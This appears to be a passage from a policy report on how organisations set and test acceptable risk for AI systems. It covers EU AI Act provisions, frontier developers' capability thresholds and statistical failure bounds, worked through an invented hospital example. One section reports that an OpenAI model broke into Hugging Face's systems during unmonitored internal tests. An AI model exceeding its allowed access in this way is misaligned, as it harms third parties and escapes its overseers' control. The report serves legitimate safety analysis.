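The choice of baseline also affects the result. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for automated vehicles that are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads that are safer overall because of them. This is stricter than a comparison with the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or distracted by their phones. The Act doesn't attach a crash rate to the standard, so someone still has to work one out, and police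 records don't sort crashes by how careful the driver normally is.

NIST notes that AI systems that replace or assist people need a human baseline, which is hard to establish because the systems do different tasks from people and do them differently. For example, a pharmacist may make more slips late in a shift, while a model may make the same error for every patient who asks about a certain tablet. Even if their average error rates over a year were equal, the model's errors would come in clusters and could injure many people before anyone noticed.

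### Weighing risk against benefit

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires a device's risks to be acceptable when weighed against its benefits to the patient, and compatible with a high level of protection of health and safety. A heart valve that carries a real chance of killing the patient during surgery can be acceptable because the patient would probably die without it. The same chance of death would be unacceptable in a device that treats wrinkles, so a single fixed limit on risk would not suit both devices.

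Weighing benefits against risks works best when the same person receives the benefit and bears the risk, as with the heart valve. It is harder to defend for a driving system that saves its owner an hour a day and puts pedestrians at risk. It also gives an organisation more room to change its mind after seeing the results, since it can cite new benefits if the risk turns out higher than expected. The hospital could argue, for instance, that quick replies prevent injuries among patients who would otherwise wait. That may be true, but the hospital should decide before testing whether to count those prevented injuries and what evidence it would need.

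### How much safer the public wants machines to be

Surveys suggest that many people would not be satisfied with a machine that only matched human performance, though most of the evidence concerns cars. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk, with some judging human-driven vehicles and others self-driving ones. The researchers compared the risk levels that equal shares of each group accepted, and estimated that self-driving vehicles would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones for people to tolerate them. About half of the respondents would regard the risk as broadly acceptable only if it were roughly a hundred times lower than the current traffic risk.

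*How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan, 2021) reports three preregistered studies, with 4,566 participants, on why people want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers. One reason is that people distrust algorithms more than humans with the same record. The other is that most people believe they drive better than average, so a car that is safer than the average driver seems to many of them less safe than driving themselves.

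These answers shouldn't be used directly as a tolerance. Respondents have trouble telling one very small probability from another, and at the time hardly any of them had ridden in a driverless car. Very strict limits can also lead to more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation modelled many possible futures for American roads. They found that allowing automated vehicles when they were 10% safer than human drivers nearly always saved more lives than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Earlier release starts preventing deaths sooner, and the model assumes that the vehicles keep improving after release. The case for early release is weaker if a system does not improve in use or if early crashes turn the public against it.

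The surveys are still evidence about what the people at risk would agree to. An organisation that settles for "no worse than a human" should expect many of them to think that standard is too low.

### What Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act requires

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management process. Under paragraph 5, the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk of the system must be "judged to be acceptable". The paragraph gives no number and does not specify who judges. Since the provider runs the process, it will make the first judgement. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act does not define "acceptable".

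Article 9(5) is more demanding in other ways. It requires providers of high-risk systems to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is "technically feasible", which on its face leaves less room for arguments about cost than ALARP does. It also requires the risk from each hazard to be acceptable, as well as the total, so one unacceptable risk makes the whole system unacceptable, however much the provider has reduced the others. Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether the same should hold for the most capable models.

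None of this binds providers yet. In May 2026 the EU adopted an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed the high-risk rules. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

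One reason for the delay was a lack of harmonised standards. These are technical standards whose references the European Commission publishes in the EU's Official Journal. A provider who follows one is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first such standard for the Act, EN 18286 on quality management, reached the Official Journal in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The others are still in development.

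The most important standard for Article 9(5) is prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management*, which CEN and CENELEC circulated as a draft for comment in May 2026. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The German standards institute, DIN, closed its public enquiry on the draft on 11 November. According to the summary in DIN's *AI Risk Management*, the draft requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, takes the same approach, so regulators and manufacturers have experience with it. But providers of new kinds of AI system often lack anything like the years of clinical data about similar products that device makers can usually draw on.

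Until the standard is final, a provider can write down and date its criteria before testing and explain where each figure came from. That record would also help to satisfy Article 9(8), and an inspector could check it.

### Limits on risks that other people bear

An organisation that sets its own risk tolerance is usually deciding how much harm to other people is acceptable. NIST acknowledges that residual risk falls directly on users and affected communities, but it mainly recommends documenting the risk and informing users about it. A patient who learns of a risk may still have to use the system because they have no other way to reach a pharmacist.

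van Lier and colleagues, a group of philosophers and robotics researchers, propose three conditions for accepting the risk that remains after all safeguards. It must be limited, justified and open to revision:

- **Limited** means that there are credible bounds on the harm. Besides likelihood and severity, the assessors consider how many people are exposed and how vulnerable they are, whether the harm can be reversed, and whether small risks could add up. A fairly frequent failure may pass if its effects are contained and easy to repair, while a low probability doesn't excuse a catastrophe.
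- **Justified** means that someone can defend the decision in public. This depends on who bears the risk, who has the power to accept it, and who can obtain protection or redress. The group cites the philosopher Behnam Taebi's distinction between acceptance and acceptability: people may put up with a technology because they lack information or alternatives, which does not make its risks ethically acceptable.
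- **Open to revision** means that the assessors can change their judgement when conditions do. The group's example is playground equipment that used to be safe and now burns children in hotter summers.

The first condition largely restates good safety engineering. The second adds more, because a system could meet every numerical limit in this section and still fail it, for example by making nearly all of its errors with patients who speak little English. The proposal offers less help with deciding whether a risk is acceptable. It has a group of experts and stakeholders judge whether the risk is acceptable, unacceptable or acceptable after further reduction, but gives no method for settling disagreements. It was also written for robots that keep learning after release, and leaves systems based on language models to future work.

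A more direct answer is for someone outside the organisation to set the risk tolerance. The FAA, for example, sets the acceptable failure probabilities for aircraft manufacturers. Ziosi and colleagues suggest that similar consistency could help with the most capable AI models. They also cite proposals for public input into the criteria, for instance through panels of people from different interest groups. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* recommends that decision-makers take explicit steps to involve the public alongside the technical analysis.

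Outside scrutiny can change a risk limit, as it did for nuclear power in Britain. HSE published the first version of its limits in 1988, invited comments and printed all of them, although it recalls that many experts thought the subject too difficult for the public. Barnes then examined the limits at the Hinkley Point inquiry and argued that the risk to any member of the public should not exceed 1 in 100,000 a year. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 a year as the general maximum for large plants but adopted Barnes's figure as its benchmark for new nuclear stations. HSE says the final judgement belongs to the people who bear the risk, with the best technical advice available to them.

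Regulators can also lack transparency. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the harmonised AI standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Regulators are slow too, and few have the staff to set a separate limit for every use of AI in every hospital. A workable compromise for ordinary deployments is that the organisation proposes a limit, people who would bear the risk examine it before testing, and a regulator can reject it.

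### The hospital's tolerance

All the figures in this example are invented. Before the hospital considered an AI assistant, its pharmacists answered all 200,000 messages a year themselves, and their mistakes caused about 3 serious injuries a year. The hospital defines a serious injury as one that kills the patient, causes lasting harm or leads to an unplanned hospital stay.

The comparisons described above would give the hospital very different limits:

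| Rule | Expected serious injuries a year, at most |
|---|---|
| No worse than pharmacists alone | 3 |
| One-third fewer than pharmacists alone | 2 |
| Four to five times as safe | 0.6 to 0.75 |
| A hundred times as safe | 0.03 |

The hospital proposes a limit of 2 to a panel of patients, some of whom want a limit below 1. The hospital replies that no test it can afford could show a rate that low, and that patients currently wait three days for an answer. The panel agrees to 2 for the first year, on condition that the hospital then reviews the limit and publishes the result.

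A limit of 2 injuries in 200,000 messages is the same as 1 per 100,000. The two figures separate if the number of messages changes. With 400,000 messages a year, the rate would allow 4 injuries, while pharmacists working alone would be expected to cause 6. The hospital makes the rate binding, because it preserves the comparison with the old service, and will look at the limit again if the volume grows. The full tolerance reads:

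*Replies prepared with the assistant and checked by a pharmacist will cause no more than 1 expected serious injury per 100,000 messages, over a year, among all patients who write to the service. The hospital must show this with 95% confidence.*

"All patients" includes those whose messages the assistant should have passed to staff, because otherwise the hospital could improve its figure by declaring difficult messages out of scope. The panel also asks that no identifiable group, such as patients over 80, face a higher rate than it did with pharmacists alone. The hospital agrees to this as an aim, but warns that it can't offer the same confidence for small groups because they send too few messages.

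The baseline is uncertain. Suppose the figure of 3 a year comes from 15 recorded injuries over five years. Allowing for chance, the true average could be anywhere from about 1.7 to 4.9 a year, at 95% confidence. If it were 1.7, a limit of 2 would permit a service slightly worse than the old one. If some injuries went unrecorded, the true average would be higher than the records suggest. The hospital can narrow the range by asking independent pharmacists to review a large sample of old replies for dangerous errors, which are much more common than injuries.

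The hospital also cannot wait and count a year's injuries to find out whether it has met the limit. If the true average were exactly 2 a year, about one year in seven would still have 4 or more. If it were 3, about two years in five would have 2 or fewer, and the hospital would wrongly conclude that it had met the limit.

HSE's bands provide a rough check. If 50,000 patients send four messages each and 2 serious injuries occur a year, each patient's yearly risk of serious injury is 1 in 25,000. If one serious injury in ten is fatal, the yearly risk of death is 1 in 250,000. This falls between HSE's boundaries of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, though the comparison is loose because HSE set them for people living near industrial plants. By that standard, the hospital would have to keep making reasonably practicable improvements even after meeting its limit.

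## How developers of the most capable models state the risk they accept

The invented hospital can state its tolerance as a number of injuries because it knows how many messages it handles and roughly how often its pharmacists' mistakes hurt people. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models are concerned with rarer and much larger harms, such as an epidemic started with a model's help, and they have no comparable record of how often these occur. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish policies on these harms, but none gives a probability of catastrophe above which it would stop. They rely instead on capability thresholds, levels of model ability that trigger required safeguards.

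### How a capability threshold works

The developer first names a dangerous ability and describes the level at which it becomes a serious concern. It then tests whether a model has reached that level. If the model has, or if the developer can't rule that out, it must put certain safeguards in place before going further.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached this level. After gathering more evidence, OpenAI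 confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra was its first model to meet a Critical threshold.

For Critical abilities, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had not finished specifying these safeguards when it needed them, so it had to work them out after it already had the model. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the result. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, put its largest planned run on hold, and isolated the computers on which models run code. It also extended its monitoring, which took computing power equal to roughly 20% of that being monitored. Some work on Astra continued under the new rules.

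The testing step can fail too. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal tests, OpenAI was not monitoring it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). If a company chooses safeguards based on a model's measured ability, underestimating that ability weakens the safeguards.

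### What the threshold leaves out

A capability test shows what a model could help someone do. The risk also depends on how many people try, how often they get past the safeguards, and how much harm follows. For a weapon that a model helps to build, the first part of the calculation might look like this:

*added attacks per year = people who try × share who get past the safeguards × increase in each one's chance of success*

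In an invented example, 100 people a year attempt an attack, and the model raises each one's chance of success by 2 percentage points. If the safeguards stop 99 of them, the model adds 0.02 attacks a year, or one every 50 years on average. If they stop 90, it adds one every 5 years. In both cases the model is equally capable and the company could truthfully report that it had safeguards. To calculate the risk, the company would also have to estimate how many people each attack would kill.

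A company that finds a dangerous ability and adds the required safeguards has followed its own rule, but it hasn't shown that the residual risk is acceptable. To show that, it would need to specify how well the safeguards must work and how much harm it is willing to risk.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has four thresholds. Two cover help with chemical or biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. The third covers AI systems with enough access and independence to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers AI that automates research.

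For known weapons, Anthropic recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using the model or stealing it. This implies that a significant increase would be an unacceptable residual risk, but Anthropic doesn't put a number on "significant". It describes catastrophic risk in general terms, as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. The numbers in its policy mostly measure ability. For example, a model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

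Anthropic used to make a firmer promise. The 2025 version of its policy described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability.

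On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with two lists, one of its own plans and one of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit alone to following the recommendations, because if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

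Anthropic still commits to delaying models that cross the research threshold, which it calls highly capable, under either of two conditions. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the relevant competitors can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Both conditions depend on what Anthropic knows about other companies, and it expects that it often won't know enough. Anthropic (2026) says in its notes on version 3.1 that it also remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but any company can do that, and outsiders cannot hold Anthropic to it.

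In another respect, the new policy comes closer to MEASURE 2.6 than the old one did. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that analyses, for each threat, the risk left after safeguards and explains whether it believes the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. But they have no declared level to compare the risk with, and they weigh the benefits after seeing the results. They could therefore change their minds about how much risk is acceptable, as the hospital could if it chose its limit after testing.

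### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It sets no such number for probability and requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Staff write a report on the safeguards, including an assessment of the residual risk, and an internal group of company leaders judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's top leadership can reject that judgement.

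The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Under the framework, staff must choose a measure and a required level of effectiveness for each safeguard, but the published text does not give the levels, so two people could read the same test results and disagree about whether OpenAI had kept its promise.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. It sets a much lower bar for severity, covering risks such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation, although OpenAI had removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). OpenAI writes that it estimates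 the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over a model. It says it will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it does not publish those levels.

OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation for how it handles the most serious risks. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said in August that it was rewriting the document, most of which dates from 2023. OpenAI wants the new version to combine its safeguards across training and deployment, which makes sense after a breach that happened before any release. In its announcement, OpenAI did not mention any plan to state an acceptable probability of harm. Until it publishes the new version, version 2, from April 2025, is the text to judge the company by.

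### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches one of them needs a safety case before external release. The safety case must show that safeguards have reduced the risk to a manageable level. The company does not specify a number of deaths or a probability that would make a risk unmanageable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of nine AI companies by a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, credits Google DeepMind with extending the framework to manipulation, misalignment and internal use of models, but finds it unclear which body in the company could halt a deployment against executives' wishes.

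Elon Musk's company xAI instead set numerical limits on test scores in its August 2025 framework. Its models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons. Their rate of dishonest answers also had to be below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will lie under pressure.

These limits are easy to check, but they are not tied to any amount of harm, such as a number of people hurt. If a model answers 1 restricted query in 20, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 phrasings of a request has about a 64% chance of getting an answer. The limit on dishonesty would allow a model that lies in 49% of test cases. It is also unclear from the figures why 1 in 20 is acceptable but 1 in 10 is not.

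The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a deployment decision, so its thresholds were in effect not binding. The institute also lists xAI among the companies that published or updated frameworks as legal deadlines approached. The two limits may therefore have changed, and xAI's latest text would show whether they are still current.

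### How outside evaluators score the frameworks

In December 2025, a group linked to SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, published a detailed comparison. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies on 65 criteria, giving some criteria more weight than others. They adapted the criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found anywhere among the 12:

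| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Risk tolerance falls under the second row, which has the lowest score even when best practices are combined. Stelling and colleagues checked whether each company defines a maximum acceptable risk, stated as a probability and a severity, and every company scored below 25%. They found that companies often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. They want explicit tolerances partly because a company that doesn't state one still sets one through its choice of safeguards, and outsiders can't easily examine it. A written tolerance also lets people see if the company later weakens it.

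The researchers assessed only whether a commitment appears in the text, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it. Their criteria follow a risk management scheme from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who is also one of the evaluators, so a low score partly measures distance from a scheme the group already favoured. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The study came before Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's second framework, so its figures describe documents that have since changed.

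For its index, the Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. On safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The other four companies received a D− or an F. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. It recommends that Anthropic restore its pledge and replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. The experts chose their own weights and their individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell how much the lack of quantitative thresholds affected a grade. Still, two evaluations with different methods both ranked Anthropic first and found that the leading frameworks lack measurable limits.

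### Marginal risk

Developers may also judge a model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to that from models already available. The argument for this is strongest when a rival has released an equally capable model with poor safeguards. An attacker would use the rival's model, so a second company that withheld its own would prevent little harm and would deprive legitimate users, including people who defend computer networks, of a useful tool.

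OpenAI says it may adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic requires approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total.

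But total risk can climb even when each release seems only slightly more dangerous than the last. Suppose the invented hospital replaced its limit of 2 serious injuries a year with a rule that each version of its assistant be no more than 10% more dangerous than the previous one. After five updates, the rule would permit 3.2 injuries a year, which is more than the 3 that pharmacists caused working alone.

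Competition between companies can produce the same drift. If one company lowers its safeguards to just above those of its weakest rival, and a second then compares itself with the first, a careful company soon looks needlessly strict. OpenAI's conditions would stop it from falling below the weakest developer, but would let it come close. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

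A fixed baseline prevents some of this. OpenAI compares a model's help with biological weapons with the help available from the tools of 2021. For its threshold on new weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A model can therefore meet these thresholds even if last year's model was nearly as dangerous. But the companies fix the baseline only for measuring what a model can do. When OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the baseline risk from other companies' current models, and that risk can rise every year.

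Marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other models already pose, helps in deciding whether withholding that model would do any good, but it can't show that the total risk from all models is tolerable. No single company controls that total. British regulators addressed the same problem in nuclear power by considering the risk from all reactors together. Anthropic recommends that third parties oversee all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate.

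### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is the closest thing to a common rule. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models. The code's safety and security chapter covers what the Act calls systemic risks, including weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

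For each of these four risks, a signatory defines tiers based on what a model can do, and may add other measures such as estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. The signatory explains how it will use them to decide whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. It then applies these criteria with a safety margin. If a risk is unacceptable, the signatory must act, for example by adding safeguards or by restricting or withdrawing the model, and may proceed only once the risk is acceptable.

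The Code lets each signatory choose both the tiers and the level of acceptable risk, so a company can reuse its existing capability thresholds. For example, the upper cybersecurity tiers in OpenAI's governance framework largely repeat the High and Critical levels of its Preparedness Framework. The Code adds a legal setting in which a regulator can ask the company to justify these tiers.

The safety margin has to allow for three kinds of error. The model may become more capable after the assessment, for instance if someone connects it to better tools. The tests may have failed to bring out its full ability. The safeguards may work less well than expected because users find ways around them. The Code does not specify how large the margin should be.

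Developers have measured the margin in terms of a model's ability. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer, meaning roughly that a model could be scaled up by a factor of six and still remain below the dangerous level. The company dropped the figure in October 2024, explaining in the policy's changelog that the science of testing was not mature enough to predict the right buffer with confidence. OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule this out, as it did with Astra. This is a sensible precaution, but it only affects when safeguards become necessary. Measuring a margin between residual risk and tolerance would require a figure for each, and neither company publishes a tolerance.

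### Why developers prefer thresholds

The developers mainly argue that nobody can yet estimate the probability of these harms well, whereas abilities can be tested. A company can count how many of a hundred laboratory problems a model solves, but it doesn't know how many people would attempt a biological attack, and it has no past attacks of this kind from which to work out a rate. Attackers also adapt to safeguards, so a failure rate measured this month may be wrong the next. For a similar reason, the FAA reserves its numerical limits for hazards that are statistically controllable. A made-up probability would also be worse than none if executives used it to justify a release.

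Another advantage of thresholds is that they can take effect before anyone has been hurt. OpenAI strengthened its controls on Astra because of test results and expert judgement, without waiting for enough cyberattacks to calculate a rate.

This is a good case for using thresholds but a weaker one for using them alone, because ability is harder to measure than the argument implies. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools and techniques may bring out more ability.

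A company without a good estimate of the risk still has to choose how much to accept. In the example of 100 would-be attackers, a company that accepts safeguards that stop 90 of them has accepted ten times the risk of one that insists on stopping 99, whether or not it knows how many attackers there really are. It could publish that choice before testing, as a limit on how many of 10,000 determined attempts may get past the safeguards. It could also state the highest probability of catastrophe it would accept, even while admitting that it can't yet show the actual probability is lower.

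## Testing to bound how often the system fails

A limit on failures is of little use unless somebody can test a system against it. Suppose the invented hospital gives its assistant 500 patient messages, and its pharmacists find nothing dangerous in the drafts. The hospital might then make one of three claims:

- **"We saw no failure"** concerns only those 500 drafts. An honest record of the test is enough to support it.
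- **"Failures are rarer than a stated rate"** also covers drafts that the assistant has not written yet. For this claim the hospital needs enough test cases, drawn independently from the conditions of use, and graders who can recognise a failure. With 500 clean tests it can claim a rate below about 1 in 167, which would still allow almost 1,200 dangerous drafts a year.
- **"Failure is impossible"** does not follow from any number of clean tests, because the next case may be the one that fails. The evidence has to come from how engineers built the system. For example, the hospital can argue that the assistant cannot send a message to a patient because the software gives it no means of sending one. It has no such argument about dangerous drafts, since a language model can produce almost any text.

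Most of the work in testing goes into the second claim.

### The zero-failure bound

Let *p* be the probability that a draft is dangerous. If the tests are independent, the chance that *n* drafts in a row are all safe is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 95% confidence, the hospital rules out any value of *p* that would give a clean run less than a 5% chance. The boundary lies where

*(1 − p)^n = 0.05*, which gives *n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)*.

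The hospital wants to show that fewer than 1 draft in 1,000 is dangerous. Putting *p* = 0.001 into the formula gives 2,994.2, so it needs 2,995 clean tests. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the upper bound after *n* clean tests is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

The 95% means that a system that writes dangerous drafts at a rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher has at most a 5% chance of getting through 2,995 tests without a failure. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this particular assistant is below the limit, because that probability also depends on what the hospital knew before testing.

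The number of tests depends heavily on the required confidence. At 99% the hospital would need 4,603 clean tests, and at 50% only 693. *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND report on driverless cars, notes that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components. A reader who sees "demonstrated reliability" without a confidence level can't tell how demanding the manufacturer's test was.

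The hospital will tolerate no more than 1 injury per 100,000 messages, but testing for injuries directly would be slow and unethical. It would take about 300,000 replies without a serious injury, or 18 months of messages to real patients. The hospital can instead test for dangerous drafts, which are more common and harm nobody if they aren't sent. It can later estimate the injury rate by combining the rate of dangerous drafts with the share that pharmacists miss and the chance that a missed draft injures a patient.

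### Allowing for failures during the test

A rule that permits no failures is hard on good systems. If the assistant's true rate were 1 in 5,000, five times better than the hospital requires, it would still fail the 2,995-draft test almost half the time. The hospital can reduce this problem by running more tests and allowing a failure or two:

| Dangerous drafts allowed | Tests needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Chance that an assistant with a true rate of 1 in 5,000 passes |
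|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 55% |
| 1 | About 4,740 | 75% |
| 2 | About 6,290 | 87% |

All three tests give 95% confidence, so an assistant with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing each one. The longer tests mainly reduce the hospital's chance of rejecting a good assistant.

The hospital has to choose a row before it starts. Suppose it plans 2,995 tests, finds one dangerous draft near the end, and then continues to 4,740 under the more lenient rule. An assistant that writes dangerous drafts at a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 now has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. If the hospital extends the test again after each failure, the probability keeps rising. Someone checking the result should ask for the dated test plan as well as the final count.

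### Graders who miss failures

The formula is based on all failures, but the hospital can count only those its graders notice. If they notice 80% of dangerous drafts, an assistant with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 appears to have a rate of 0.8 in 1,000. The hospital therefore needs about 3,740 clean tests to rule out a true rate of 1 in 1,000. If graders notice only 50%, it needs about 5,990.

The hospital can measure how often the graders catch dangerous drafts by planting some. In the invented example, it plants 200 and the graders catch 171, or 85.5%. To allow for chance, the hospital assumes that they catch only 80%. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, including those caused by gaps in the patient's record.

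Evaluators often lack a fully reliable set of correct answers to grade against. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators compare many AI systems with existing human or automated systems that nobody formally certified. If the hospital's graders and the pharmacists who wrote its old replies share a mistaken belief about a medicine, the graders will mark the same mistake as correct in the assistant's drafts.

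For three months, the hospital's pharmacists answer every patient as before, while the assistant drafts replies that nobody sends. Graders review 3,750 randomly chosen drafts, which takes 250 hours at four minutes each, and find none of them dangerous. The hospital can now claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 draft in 1,000 is dangerous. At 200,000 messages a year, that still allows for up to 200 dangerous drafts.

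### Why testing alone cannot reach very low rates

The hospital would need ten times as many tests to establish a limit ten times lower. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, showed that this soon becomes impractical. They considered a flight control program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which is an average of one failure every 10 billion hours. An engineer testing a single copy would expect to wait 1,141,550 years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait would still be 114 years.

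Testing can still take too long even if engineers track how reliability improves as they repair the software and project the trend. Butler and Finelli made such a projection with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to about 0.0008 over six successive bugs. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

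Butler and Finelli found one exception that matters for language models. If a system receives inputs rarely but engineers can test each input quickly, they can compress years of use into a short test. For a system with one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the expected wait for a failure at the same target falls to 1.3 years. The hospital's assistant has some of this advantage because it can draft a year's replies in far less than a year. But Butler and Finelli add that testers must also decide whether each answer is correct, and a pharmacist needs four minutes to check each of the assistant's drafts. Showing a failure rate below 1 in a million would take about 3 million graded drafts, or 200,000 hours of reading, even if the graders missed nothing.

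Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini gave a rule of thumb in 1993. If a system has run for some time without failing, and engineers know nothing else about it, it has only about a one in two chance of running for the same time again without failing. A year without an accident is therefore weak evidence that the next ten years will be accident-free.

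Driverless cars present the same problem. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. To estimate the rate to within 20%, the maker would need to observe 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

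Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles of driving could be enough to test for injuries, which are about 70 times more common than deaths. For deaths, they concluded that test driving alone cannot provide the evidence needed before release. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that it could be impossible to gauge safety accurately until very many of the vehicles are on the road, when the public is already bearing the risk.

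### What Waymo's mileage can support

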